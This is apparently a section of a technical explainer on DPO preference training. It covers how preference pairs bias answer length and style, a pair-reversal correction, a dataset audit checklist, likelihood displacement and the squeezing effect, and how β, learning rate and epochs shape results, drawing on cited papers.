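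Yamamoto and Kawahara trained models on these pairs with DPO and three related methods. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that pulls the margin Δ, without the factor β, towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). KTO scores each response individually as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two responses. SamPO counts an equal number of tokens from each response, as described in the section on corrections for length. Each model then answered each of 4,609 multiple-choice questions eight times from memory.

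| Training | Mean words | Median words | Answers in the required format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28 | 11 | 95.4% | 56.21% |
| DPO | 15 | 5 | 97.1% | 54.64% |
| IPO | 19 | 7 | 54.8% | 45.98% |
| KTO | 2 | 2 | 100.0% | 54.47% |
| SamPO | 2 | 2 | 99.6% | 57.32% |

These results are from the end of training, and accuracy counts only answers in the required format. The paper's text groups IPO with the methods whose answers shrank to two words, but IPO's mean length in the paper's own measurements is 19. KTO and SamPO did reduce the answers to just "Answer: X."

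All four methods shortened the answers, including SamPO, which is meant to remove the influence of length. Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest that SamPO no longer pushes long rejected responses down in proportion to their length, so training mainly pulls the model towards the chosen format, which the shortest answer satisfies. They did not test this explanation.

Shorter answers were not always less accurate. KTO and SamPO both gave two-word answers, leaving out the reasoning that the prompts asked for, but KTO scored below the original model and SamPO above it. SamPO's 1.1-point lead over the original model is too small to rely on, because Yamamoto and Kawahara ran SamPO only once, and three runs of their own method had a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

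With the same pairs but twice the learning rate, DPO did not shorten answers. Their mean length afterwards was 223 words, and only 64% kept the required format. A later section on learning rates discusses this result.

### Cancelling the style difference

One approach is to discard pairs whose rejected answer is correct. This avoids training the model against correct answers, but in the remaining pairs the chosen responses are still short and the rejected ones long. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead keep the pairs that differ only in style and reverse them, so that the model's own correct answer is preferred.

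Their illustration has five pairs, two that differ in fact and style and three that differ only in style. Suppose each pair pushes the model by 1 in the style direction, and each factual pair also pushes it by 1 towards the correct fact. The totals under each treatment are

- ordinary DPO: style 5 · 1 = 5, fact 2
- style-only pairs discarded: style 2 · 1 = 2, fact 2
- style-only pairs reversed, with weight 2/3: style 2 · 1 − 3 · (2/3) = 0, fact 2

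The weight w on the reversed pairs depends on p, the share of pairs that differ in fact. Setting the style total to zero gives p − w(1 − p) = 0, so w = p/(1 − p). Here p = 0.4, so w = 2/3. In the article data p is about 1/3, so w is about 1/2.

At its best checkpoint, the model trained with the reversed-pair method wrote answers of 200 words on average and scored 59.17%, almost 3 points above the original model. Across three runs, the average gain was 2.3 points at the best checkpoint but only 0.6 at the end of training. Yamamoto and Kawahara also report that accuracy fell to 55.82% without the reversal, but that run used a higher learning rate. The full method scored 56.61% at that rate, so removing the reversal lowered accuracy by less than a point.

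A second benchmark gives stronger evidence. Its questions are about facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year, and the chosen answers average three words. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran the comparison on three models, each with its own rejected answers.

| Model | Rejected answer longer | Rejected answer correct | Mean words: before, DPO, reversed pairs | Accuracy: before, DPO, reversed pairs |
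|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 85% | 6, 40, 272 | 88.5%, 73.8%, 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 87% | 7, 3, 33 | 84.4%, 48.5%, 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 100.0% | 27% | 10, 3, 10 | 68.4%, 67.3%, 91.6% |

Length and accuracy depended on different properties of the preference pairs. DPO did little harm to Gemma's accuracy, because most of its rejected answers were wrong, but it still cut the answers to three words. DPO shortened the mean answer for the two models whose rejected answers were nearly always longer than the chosen ones. For Llama, where the length imbalance was mild, the median fell only from four words to three, and a few runaway answers raised the mean to 40. Three models with one run each can't establish a rule, but the pattern fits the gradient argument.

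The cancellation depends on the strong assumptions that the margin is the sum of a factual part and a style part, and that the style part is the same for every pair. The second assumption cannot be exactly true when rejected responses vary in length. The proof covers only the average gradient at the first step and doesn't address leakage. A judge model sorts the pairs, without a human check.

Reversing pairs also caused the opposite failure, responses that were too long. Every chosen response about the articles ended with the same template and an end-of-sequence token. With two thirds of the pairs reversed, training lowered the probability of stopping at that point, and in early runs the model repeated a sentence until it reached the length cap. Yamamoto and Kawahara then left the end-of-sequence token out of the summed log-probabilities, which reduced the repetition but did not end it. On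 the article questions, 2.8% of answers exceeded 1,000 words at the best checkpoint and 14% at the end of training. One answer stated the chosen option near the start and then repeated the same sentence 23 times.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss excessive length and repetition. After training on reversed pairs, the Llama model wrote more than 1,000 words in 18% of its answers to the questions about changing facts, and the judge still marked 98.8% of those long answers correct. One contained the same sentence about a footballer's time in the Hungarian national team 113 times.

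### An audit of the pairs

Checking a dataset for these problems takes little work and no training run. The checks should use the final training pairs, after any filtering and truncation, because filtering can change the length difference. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) shows this with a pool of preference pairs called Human-155k, in which the chosen response was the shorter one 40.3% of the time. In the tenth of the pool selected by TracIn, a method that uses gradients to estimate how useful each example is, the figure was 80.6%, compared with 39.9% in a random tenth. Someone who checked only the full pool would have expected training to produce longer responses, if anything.

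1. Count the share of pairs in which the chosen response is shorter, and report equal lengths separately. It is best to measure length in the model's own tokens. With about 300 pairs, chance alone gives a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points around 50%, so a figure of 68% is a clear imbalance.

2. Calculate the mean and median of the chosen length minus the rejected length. The share and the mean can point in opposite directions. If the chosen response is 10 tokens shorter in seven pairs and 50 tokens longer in three, it is shorter 70% of the time but 8 tokens longer on average. As DPO sums over tokens, a few large gaps may outweigh many small ones, so the pairs with large gaps deserve a separate count.

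3. Repeat both measurements for each type of prompt. If the chosen response is 60 tokens longer for essays and 60 tokens shorter for factual questions, equal numbers of each give a mean gap of zero. The model's output depends on the prompt, so training can lengthen one kind of answer and shorten the other.

4. Count style features in the chosen and rejected responses, such as bullet points, headings, stock phrases, colloquial wording and average sentence length. Then check which of them go with brevity, and repeat the counts on pairs of nearly equal length.

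5. Read a random sample of pairs and estimate how often the rejected response is as good in content as the chosen one. A high share, such as the two thirds in the article data, means that much of the training signal concerns form.

Published audits show that preference datasets differ in how much they favour longer responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a set of human preferences in which chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of under 2%. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in the MultiPref dataset, when one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time. After DPO on that data, a model with half a billion parameters wrote 96 tokens more than its reference model. The same audit found that markdown formatting also had a consistent advantage, with responses that used it beating those that didn't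 at odds of about 2.7 to 1.

An overall average can also hide a strong preference within a group. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) examined preferences attributed to different kinds of people. The length gap was close to zero overall, but the pairs for AI professors strongly favoured longer responses.

The openings of responses are worth comparing separately, because an average over whole responses could dilute a difference there, such as most chosen responses starting with the same phrase. The opening also influences everything the model writes after it. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on only the first 40% of each response. On one dataset, this gave 76.35% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 75.85% with full responses. They also found that a DPO model differed most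 from its reference model in the early tokens.

When the audit finds an imbalance, matching lengths within each pair is a stricter remedy than balancing the whole dataset, because it limits s in every pair and so reduces both the average gap and the leakage. It does not remove styles that tend to be brief, such as the colloquial Chinese in Qian's length-matched essays. In that case, one can find or write pairs in which the colloquial response is the longer one.

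## Why the loss can make good responses less likely

Even with well-balanced preference pairs, DPO can lower the probability of the responses it is meant to promote. Its loss depends only on Δ, the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, after some training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of −10 and the rejected one −40. Then Δ = 30, βΔ = 3 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049, so this pair can reduce it little further. Yet the chosen response is now e^10, or about 22,000, times less probable than under the reference model. The loss would be the same if the log-ratios were +30 and 0.

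A fall of 10 in the response's log-probability, spread evenly over 200 tokens, makes each token only about 5% less probable. But the lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss does not restrict which ones gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and listed six earlier papers that had reported it.

The loss allows the chosen response to become less likely, but this does not explain why it does. The gradient at every step includes a term that favours the chosen response, so something else must outweigh that term. Because the model uses the same parameters for both responses, training against the rejected response can also lower the probability of the chosen one. The explanations below differ mainly in how this happens.

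### A loss with many solutions

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), some of whom co-invented DPO, illustrate the missing constraint in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* with three possible responses to one prompt. The dataset contains two contradictory pairs, one with y₁ preferred to y₂ and the other with y₂ preferred to y₁, and y₃ appears in neither. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the three responses meet this condition. So do probabilities of (0, 0, 1), at least as a limit, and the model then always gives y₃, which nobody has judged.

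The loss has an exact minimum in this example because the preferences contradict each other. With one consistent pair, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as Δ grows. Even then, adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves Δ unchanged, so a model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.5 can have the same loss as one that gives it 0.001. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so a great many models fit the preferences equally well.

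To test whether training reaches such solutions, Rafailov and colleagues built a small tree with three possible moves at each step, which stand in for tokens. They first trained a recurrent neural network on one path through the tree, then trained it on a single preference for that path over another. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops increasing the margin once it reaches a fixed size. With all three, both paths in the pair lost probability and some paths outside the data gained a substantial amount. Since IPO and SLiC both have a finite target for the margin, DPO's lack of one cannot be the whole cause. The tree is far simpler than a language model, and the argument does not predict which unseen paths will gain probability.

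### Pushing down unlikely text

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a prediction. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. Consider one training step that pushes down a single token r. In the simplest case, where only the last layer of the model changes, the logits move as follows:

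- the logit of r changes by −k(1 − p_r)
- the logit of every other token i changes by +k · p_i

Here p is a token's current probability and k is the step size. Each token's logit rises in proportion to p, so the most probable token's logit rises most. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, tokens with smaller increases can become less probable even though their logits rose. The table shows two cases with k = 1, which is far larger than a real training step.

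| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected token unlikely, before | 60% | 30% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| Rejected token unlikely, after | 68.0% | 25.2% | 6.9% | 0.002% |
| Rejected token likely, before | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Rejected token likely, after | 54.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 13.5% |

In the first case, the rejected token had almost no probability to begin with, so nearly all of the 8 percentage points that the step added to A came from B and C, which the step did not target. In the second case, the added probability came from the rejected token, and B's probability rose slightly.

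Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in this one-token setting, the rejected token always loses probability and the most probable of the others always gains. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on how uneven the distribution is. In a demonstration with 50 options, they pushed down one whose probability was about 0.001%. The most probable option rose sharply and all the others fell, including three that had been fairly likely. When all 50 started at about 2%, the lost probability spread evenly among the others.

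Preference datasets often contain responses that people or other models wrote, so the model being trained already assigns low probability to many tokens in the rejected responses. DPO keeps lowering that probability because its weight σ(−βΔ) depends on the pair's margin Δ, not on how improbable the rejected response has become.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic dialogues or from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by an AI model. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. During DPO, the probability of every kind of response they tracked fell.

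They found the missing probability by recording the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. Over eight epochs, the sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90. The sum isn't the log-probability of an actual answer, because each prediction is based on the preceding text of the chosen response, not on text the model generated. But its rise shows that the model's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated on the most likely token.

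This process could plausibly narrow a model's style. If one continuation dominates at each position, repeated samples will tend to resemble one another. The dominant continuation is the one the model already favoured, which may not be the one the preference data favoured. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same process makes repeated phrases more likely, but they did not measure variety across samples, so the link to narrow style is an inference.

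As a remedy based on the theory, they ran SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. This slowed the fall in the probability of the tracked responses and the rise in the probability of the most likely tokens. On dialogue prompts, two judge models compared a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with one trained normally.

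| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.543 |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO and better after it, as the theory predicts, although the judges differ on the size of the improvement. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate responses from the comparison. Both models produced some, but the model with extra SFT did so less often.

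The derivation covers only the push against the rejected token. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that when the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the push in favour of the chosen token cancels much of the squeezing. Squeezing should therefore matter mainly after the two responses diverge, which is usually almost all of a long answer.

### Responses that are too similar

Cancellation does not always prevent the chosen response from becoming less likely. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses, so only the shared prompt preceded each response. Each prompt contained a statement and a question about whether the model agreed with it. They ran one epoch of SFT on the chosen tokens, then applied DPO. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

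| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The third row shows the largest fall, but it is harmless because the variants differ only in capitals or a leading space. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign. In the first row, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes", which they call catastrophic displacement.

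The loss can make a good response less likely because of how a model computes logits. A token's logit is the inner product of the token's own vector and the hidden embedding, a vector that represents the text so far. In a simplified example, these vectors have one dimension, which records how negative a word is, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one, a training step moves the hidden embedding in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. The logits then change by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The logit for "No" rises relative to the logit for "Never", which lowers the loss, but the logit for "Yes" rises relative to both.

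Real vectors have many dimensions, and training changes the tokens' vectors too, which helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that the pressure on the chosen token nevertheless grows with the similarity between its vector and the rejected token's. For responses of several tokens they derive a score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, a separate model was trained on each of five groups of 512 pairs, taken from around five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. On UltraFeedback, the groups ranked in exactly the same order by size of fall as by score. The highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while the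 chosen responses in the lowest-scoring pairs became more likely.

Length strongly influences the CHES score. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. If they all equalled 1, CHES would reduce to T_c · (T_r − T_c), where T_c and T_r are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens. A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 300 would score 20,000, and the reverse would score −60,000. Razin and colleagues find that the rejected response is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, so these pairs also favour brevity. The two rival measures they tested, edit distance and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, predicted the falls in likelihood poorly. They did not compare CHES with the plain difference in length, which might have predicted the falls well.

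Displacement also changed what models wrote. Razin and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, the share of prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the share for Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals instead. Adding a supervised term, covered in a later section, also raised them, but by less.

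*Unintentional Unalignment* and *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* therefore describe different mechanisms. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as the same phenomenon. The terms are clearer if "likelihood displacement" means the observed fall in likelihood and "squeezing effect" means one of its possible causes.

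### How hard the loss pushes on the rejected response

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the rejected response's gradient is larger than the chosen one's by a factor of π(y_c | x)/π(y_r | x). As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit (when β is below 1) and the chosen one's vanishes. They conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses, and that the lost probability spreads among responses outside the data.

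This overstates the imbalance. Training changes parameters through the log-probabilities, and the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, with magnitude βσ(−βΔ). A milder imbalance remains for individual tokens. The gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it is a tenth of its maximum size for a chosen token with a probability of 0.9, but almost its maximum size for a rejected token with a probability of 0.001. This agrees with the squeezing account and involves no infinite gradients.

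Yan and colleagues demonstrate the fall in a toy network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, of which four were chosen, four were rejected and two never appeared in the data. The chosen and rejected responses each started at a probability of 0.12. Over 500 epochs, the chosen responses first gained probability, then lost it to the unseen ones. This looks like dispersion, which would increase variety, whereas squeezing would reduce variety by concentrating probability on a favourite. But the two are hard to distinguish with only two unseen responses. The network also started from a fairly even distribution, and Ren and Sutherland's theory predicts spreading in that case too.

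In the toy example, the decline was milder when the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, as the model's own samples might, than when either started at 0.02. Yan and colleagues then tested the same idea on mathematics problems, using two Baichuan2 models with 13 billion and 33 billion parameters. They varied whether the responses in each pair came from the model itself or from elsewhere. The figures are the shares of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

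| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| The model | The model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Elsewhere | The model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| The model | Elsewhere | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the theory well, since it did worst when the rejected responses came from elsewhere. The larger model's results don't, since it beat the original model and came within a point of the best result when both responses came from elsewhere. The sources also differed in quality and style, so even the smaller model's results may not be due to probability alone.

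Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to control how training pushes down the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks clearly below the chosen ones. The loss on these pairs is small, but the remaining gradient can still do damage. The sharpness-aware paper argues that pushing down rejected responses amplifies errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. To counter this, it uses an optimiser that favours flatter regions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and uses that analysis to identify harmful tokens before each update.

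Weakening the push against the rejected response helps only up to a point. Yan and colleagues gave the rejected response its own, smaller β and tested the result on poem writing. With the chosen response's β at 0.1, performance stopped improving consistently once the rejected response's β fell below about 0.08.

### Whether falling likelihood does harm

Rafailov and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, argue that a fall in the chosen responses' probability is what one should expect. The reference model has usually had SFT on those same responses, so they resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio over samples from the reference model is

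average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

This average log-ratio is zero when the trained and reference models are identical and negative when they differ. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and training shifts them to 0.7 and 0.3. The average is then (log 1.4 + log 0.6)/2 = −0.087, even if the shift was an improvement.

They checked this against the quality of summaries from Pythia models of three sizes, trained with three losses and seven values of β. As the chosen responses lost probability, the models' win rates first rose and then fell. The fall may not have been caused by that loss of probability, because the models were also moving away from the reference model in other ways.

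*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier paper that drew a stronger conclusion from the same KL argument, that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues' results contradict this. Chosen responses became more likely in pairs with low CHES scores, and in the refusal experiment when it used human-labelled responses from a range of other models. The KL argument applies only to the extent that the chosen responses are typical of the reference model's output.

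Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction training, because DPO has worked well there. The refusal experiment shows that it can also be serious. The log-probabilities of chosen responses can fall in either case, so telling the two apart requires checking which responses became more likely.

### From lost probability to shorter answers

Responses get shorter if the end-of-sequence token is among the tokens that gain probability, and even a small gain can shorten them a lot. Raising the stopping probability at each position from 0.5% to 2% cuts the average response from 200 tokens to 50. This requires the token's logit to rise by only 1.4, and the probability of continuing falls only from 99.5% to 98%.

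DPO's loss can favour such a shift. In a hypothetical example with β = 0.1, the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 400, and the stopping probability rises from 0.5% to 2% while nothing else changes.

1. The chosen response's log-probability falls by about 1.6. Its ending is four times as probable, but each of its 199 continuations is slightly less so.
2. The rejected response has 399 continuations, so its log-probability falls by about 4.7.
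3. Δ rises from 0 to about 3.0, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.553.

The loss has fallen, but the model's answers are now a quarter as long as the chosen response. If the chosen and rejected responses swapped lengths, the same shift would raise the loss, so training would favour a lower stopping probability and longer answers.

The calculation also connects length collapse to displacement. A 200-token ending is most probable when the stopping probability is 0.5%, so raising or lowering that value makes the chosen response less probable. The change still improves the DPO objective whenever the rejected response loses more probability, so training can produce answers shorter than any in the chosen data.

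Squeezing may explain how the gradient causes the shift. The chosen response ends halfway through the 400-token rejected one, so after that point no chosen token offsets the downward push on the rejected tokens. Where a rejected token starts a new sentence or paragraph, the most probable alternative may be the end-of-sequence token. If so, lowering the rejected token's probability would make the model more likely to stop there. In mid-sentence, the probability would go to another word, with no direct effect on length.

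DPO can also make a model less likely to stop, because it lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token that normally ends a rejected response. The model may then run on past a complete answer or repeat itself. The closest thing to a test of this is Yamamoto and Kawahara's partial fix for run-on answers, which suggests that the push on that token was one cause among several. In a long rejected response, hundreds of indirect pushes may favour stopping while one direct push opposes it, and theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

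The stopping probability in a real model varies from position to position. That squeezing leads to short answers is also an inference, because the experiments on squeezing and displacement measured the probabilities of whole responses and of the most likely tokens, not of the end-of-sequence token. A direct test would record that token's probability at the end of every sentence in a fixed set of texts, before and after DPO. Comparing runs in which the rejected responses are longer with runs in which they are shorter would show whether the change in probability depends on the response lengths in the preference pairs.

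Rafailov and colleagues measured a related effect of model size. When they fitted the implicit reward of generated summaries to length alone, length explained much more of the variation in reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Qian's essay-writing model, with 0.6 billion parameters, would fit that pattern, though its answers became shorter, while the preferences in the summary data tend to favour longer text.

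## Setting β, the learning rate and the number of epochs

The preference pairs largely determine the direction in which DPO changes a model's answers, while β, the learning rate and the number of epochs determine how much the answers change. If the change is large enough, these settings can affect its direction too. Yamamoto and Kawahara got a terse model at one learning rate and a rambling one when they doubled the rate and kept the same pairs.

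### β at the ideal optimum

Suppose a reference model writes in three styles, which make up 20%, 30% and 50% of its answers and have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The table shows each style's share under the optimal model, calculated by multiplying its original share by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescaling so that the shares sum to 1. The last column shows the chance that two independent answers share a style.

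| | Reward 1 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0 | Two answers share a style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 32% | 39% | 29% | 34% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 72% |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 95% |

At β = 1, variety rises slightly because the reward shifts probability away from the style that was most common before training. At β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the better-liked style over the other by e⁴, or about 55, so a style that readers like almost as much as the best one nearly disappears. A small β can therefore narrow a model's style even with perfect data and training.

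β also limits how far the optimal model can be from the reference. As Yamamoto and Kawahara point out, the optimal model must score at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. It follows that

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ (average reward under π* − average reward under π_ref) / β

In the example with β = 0.1, the average reward rises from 0.44 to 0.97, so the limit on the KL divergence is about 5.3. The actual divergence is only 1.1, so the limit is loose. It also applies only to the ideal optimum, and a model in training can exceed it.

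### β during a training run

β appears twice in the gradient of the DPO loss. It scales the first gradient by β/2, and through the weight σ(−βΔ) it determines how large a pair's margin must become before the pair stops contributing much. The table uses a weight of 0.12, about a quarter of the starting value, which a pair reaches when βΔ = 2.

| β | Factor in the first gradient | Δ at a weight of 0.12 | Average change per token |
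|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes two responses of 200 tokens each, with half of Δ coming from gains in the chosen response and half from losses in the rejected one. A gain of 0.5 would make a token 1.65 times as probable, which is impossible if its probability is already 0.9.

A chosen response's log-probability can rise only to zero. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, chosen responses had an average log-probability of about −90 after SFT, so they could gain at most about 90. For such a pair to reach a margin of 200, the rejected response's log-probability must fall by at least about 110. With a small β, DPO can therefore keep lowering the log-probability of rejected responses long after the chosen ones have little left to gain.

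Many runs with β = 0.01 end before the gradient weights on the preference pairs start to shrink. When βΔ is small, the loss is approximately log 2 − βΔ/2, which is linear in Δ, so every pair gets about the same weight. The amount of training, rather than β, then limits how far the model moves.

Practitioners have described breakdowns at both high and low β. In a Hugging Face discussion, BramVanroy (2024) described a model trained for one epoch with β = 0.01, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the chosen responses and a weaker model's as the rejected ones. The training loss fell to 0.021 and the model ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly, but in use it often broke down after one or two tokens and printed slashes and asterisks endlessly. At β = 0.01, an average loss of 0.021 requires an average Δ of at least 385, so the model had moved very far from its reference. Lowering the learning rate from 5 ×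 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁷, dropping some of the data and shortening the maximum length did not fix the problem.

Another participant had seen similar behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model when β was above 0.5, and also after training for too many epochs. These reports are anecdotes without controlled comparisons, so they can't establish a safe range for β.

The larger first gradient probably does not explain a breakdown at high β, because most training runs use AdamW or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. Multiplying every gradient by five therefore hardly changes the updates. However, raising β also changes the balance between pairs. With β = 0.5, a pair with Δ = −4 has a weight of 0.88 and a pair with Δ = 4 has a weight of 0.12, so the pair that the model gets wrong counts about seven times as much. With β = 0.01, the weights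 are 0.51 and 0.49. A high β could concentrate training on the pairs that are hardest to fit, including mislabelled ones, although nobody in the discussion tested this.

DPO uses the same β to scale the trained model's log-probabilities and the reference model's. In *Continued musing on DPO*, a 2024 blog post, Kyunghyun Cho argues for giving the reference model its own coefficient. DPO treats two reference models differently when they rank the same responses identically but with very different confidence.

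Cho also suspects that DPO's success owes more to luck and tuning, including early stopping, than to the method itself. He argues in part that a model identical to its reference starts with almost no loss and so has little to learn. That is true of the hinge-loss variant he analyses, but in ordinary DPO every pair contributes from the first step. His point about early stopping has better support.

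### Quality against distance from the reference model

The most systematic early evidence comes from the 2024 paper on over-optimisation by Rafailov and colleagues, which is now mainly of historical interest because it relies mostly on Pythia models and Reddit summaries. They tested three model sizes and seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate first rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model.

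Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models with a weak constraint reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, their win rate declined while their KL divergence kept rising.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula from earlier research on RLHF:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

Here R is quality, measured by the win rate, and a and b are fitted constants. R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in quality, but don't favour this formula.

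Models trained with the same β ended up at different distances from the reference model. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones and started to get worse almost immediately. Models trained with IPO generally stayed closer to the reference than those trained with the other two losses, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. A value of β that works for one model or loss may therefore work poorly for another.

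Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. In an extreme case, BramVanroy's model ranked nearly all pairs correctly but produced unusable output.

Length influenced what the models learned even when they stayed close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found this influence strongest in their smallest model, but in models of every size it was stronger after a small departure from the reference than after a large one. This fits the dialogue experiment by Park and colleagues, in which answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. A large β or an early stop may limit how much length changes, but the change may already have begun. A length penalty altered the curves but did not remove the eventual decline in quality.

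### The learning rate

More recently, Yamamoto and Kawahara tested three constant learning rates on the article questions, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for one epoch at each, with β = 0.1. The table gives accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, for ordinary DPO and for their own method, which reverses the pairs that differ only in style. The model scored 56.21% before preference training.

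| Learning rate | DPO, best | DPO, final | Reversed pairs, best | Reversed pairs, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.77% | 47.01% | 56.61% | 50.56% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.01% | 54.64% | 59.17% | 57.98% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.53% | 56.27% | 58.01% | 57.22% |

At the highest learning rate, both methods ended about 6 points below their best checkpoint. At the lowest rate, ordinary DPO lost 0.3 points and the reversed-pair method lost 0.8. The original DPO paper used the highest rate, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ is now a common choice for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

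The learning rate also affected whether DPO shortened or lengthened answers. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the mean length fell from 28 words to 15, while at 1 × 10⁻⁶ it rose to 223. The median at the higher rate was only 35, so some answers were extremely long.

The 47.01% accuracy at the higher learning rate covers only the 64% of answers that kept the required format, so it understates the damage. Roughly 30% of all the model's answers kept the format and were correct, compared with about 54% before training.

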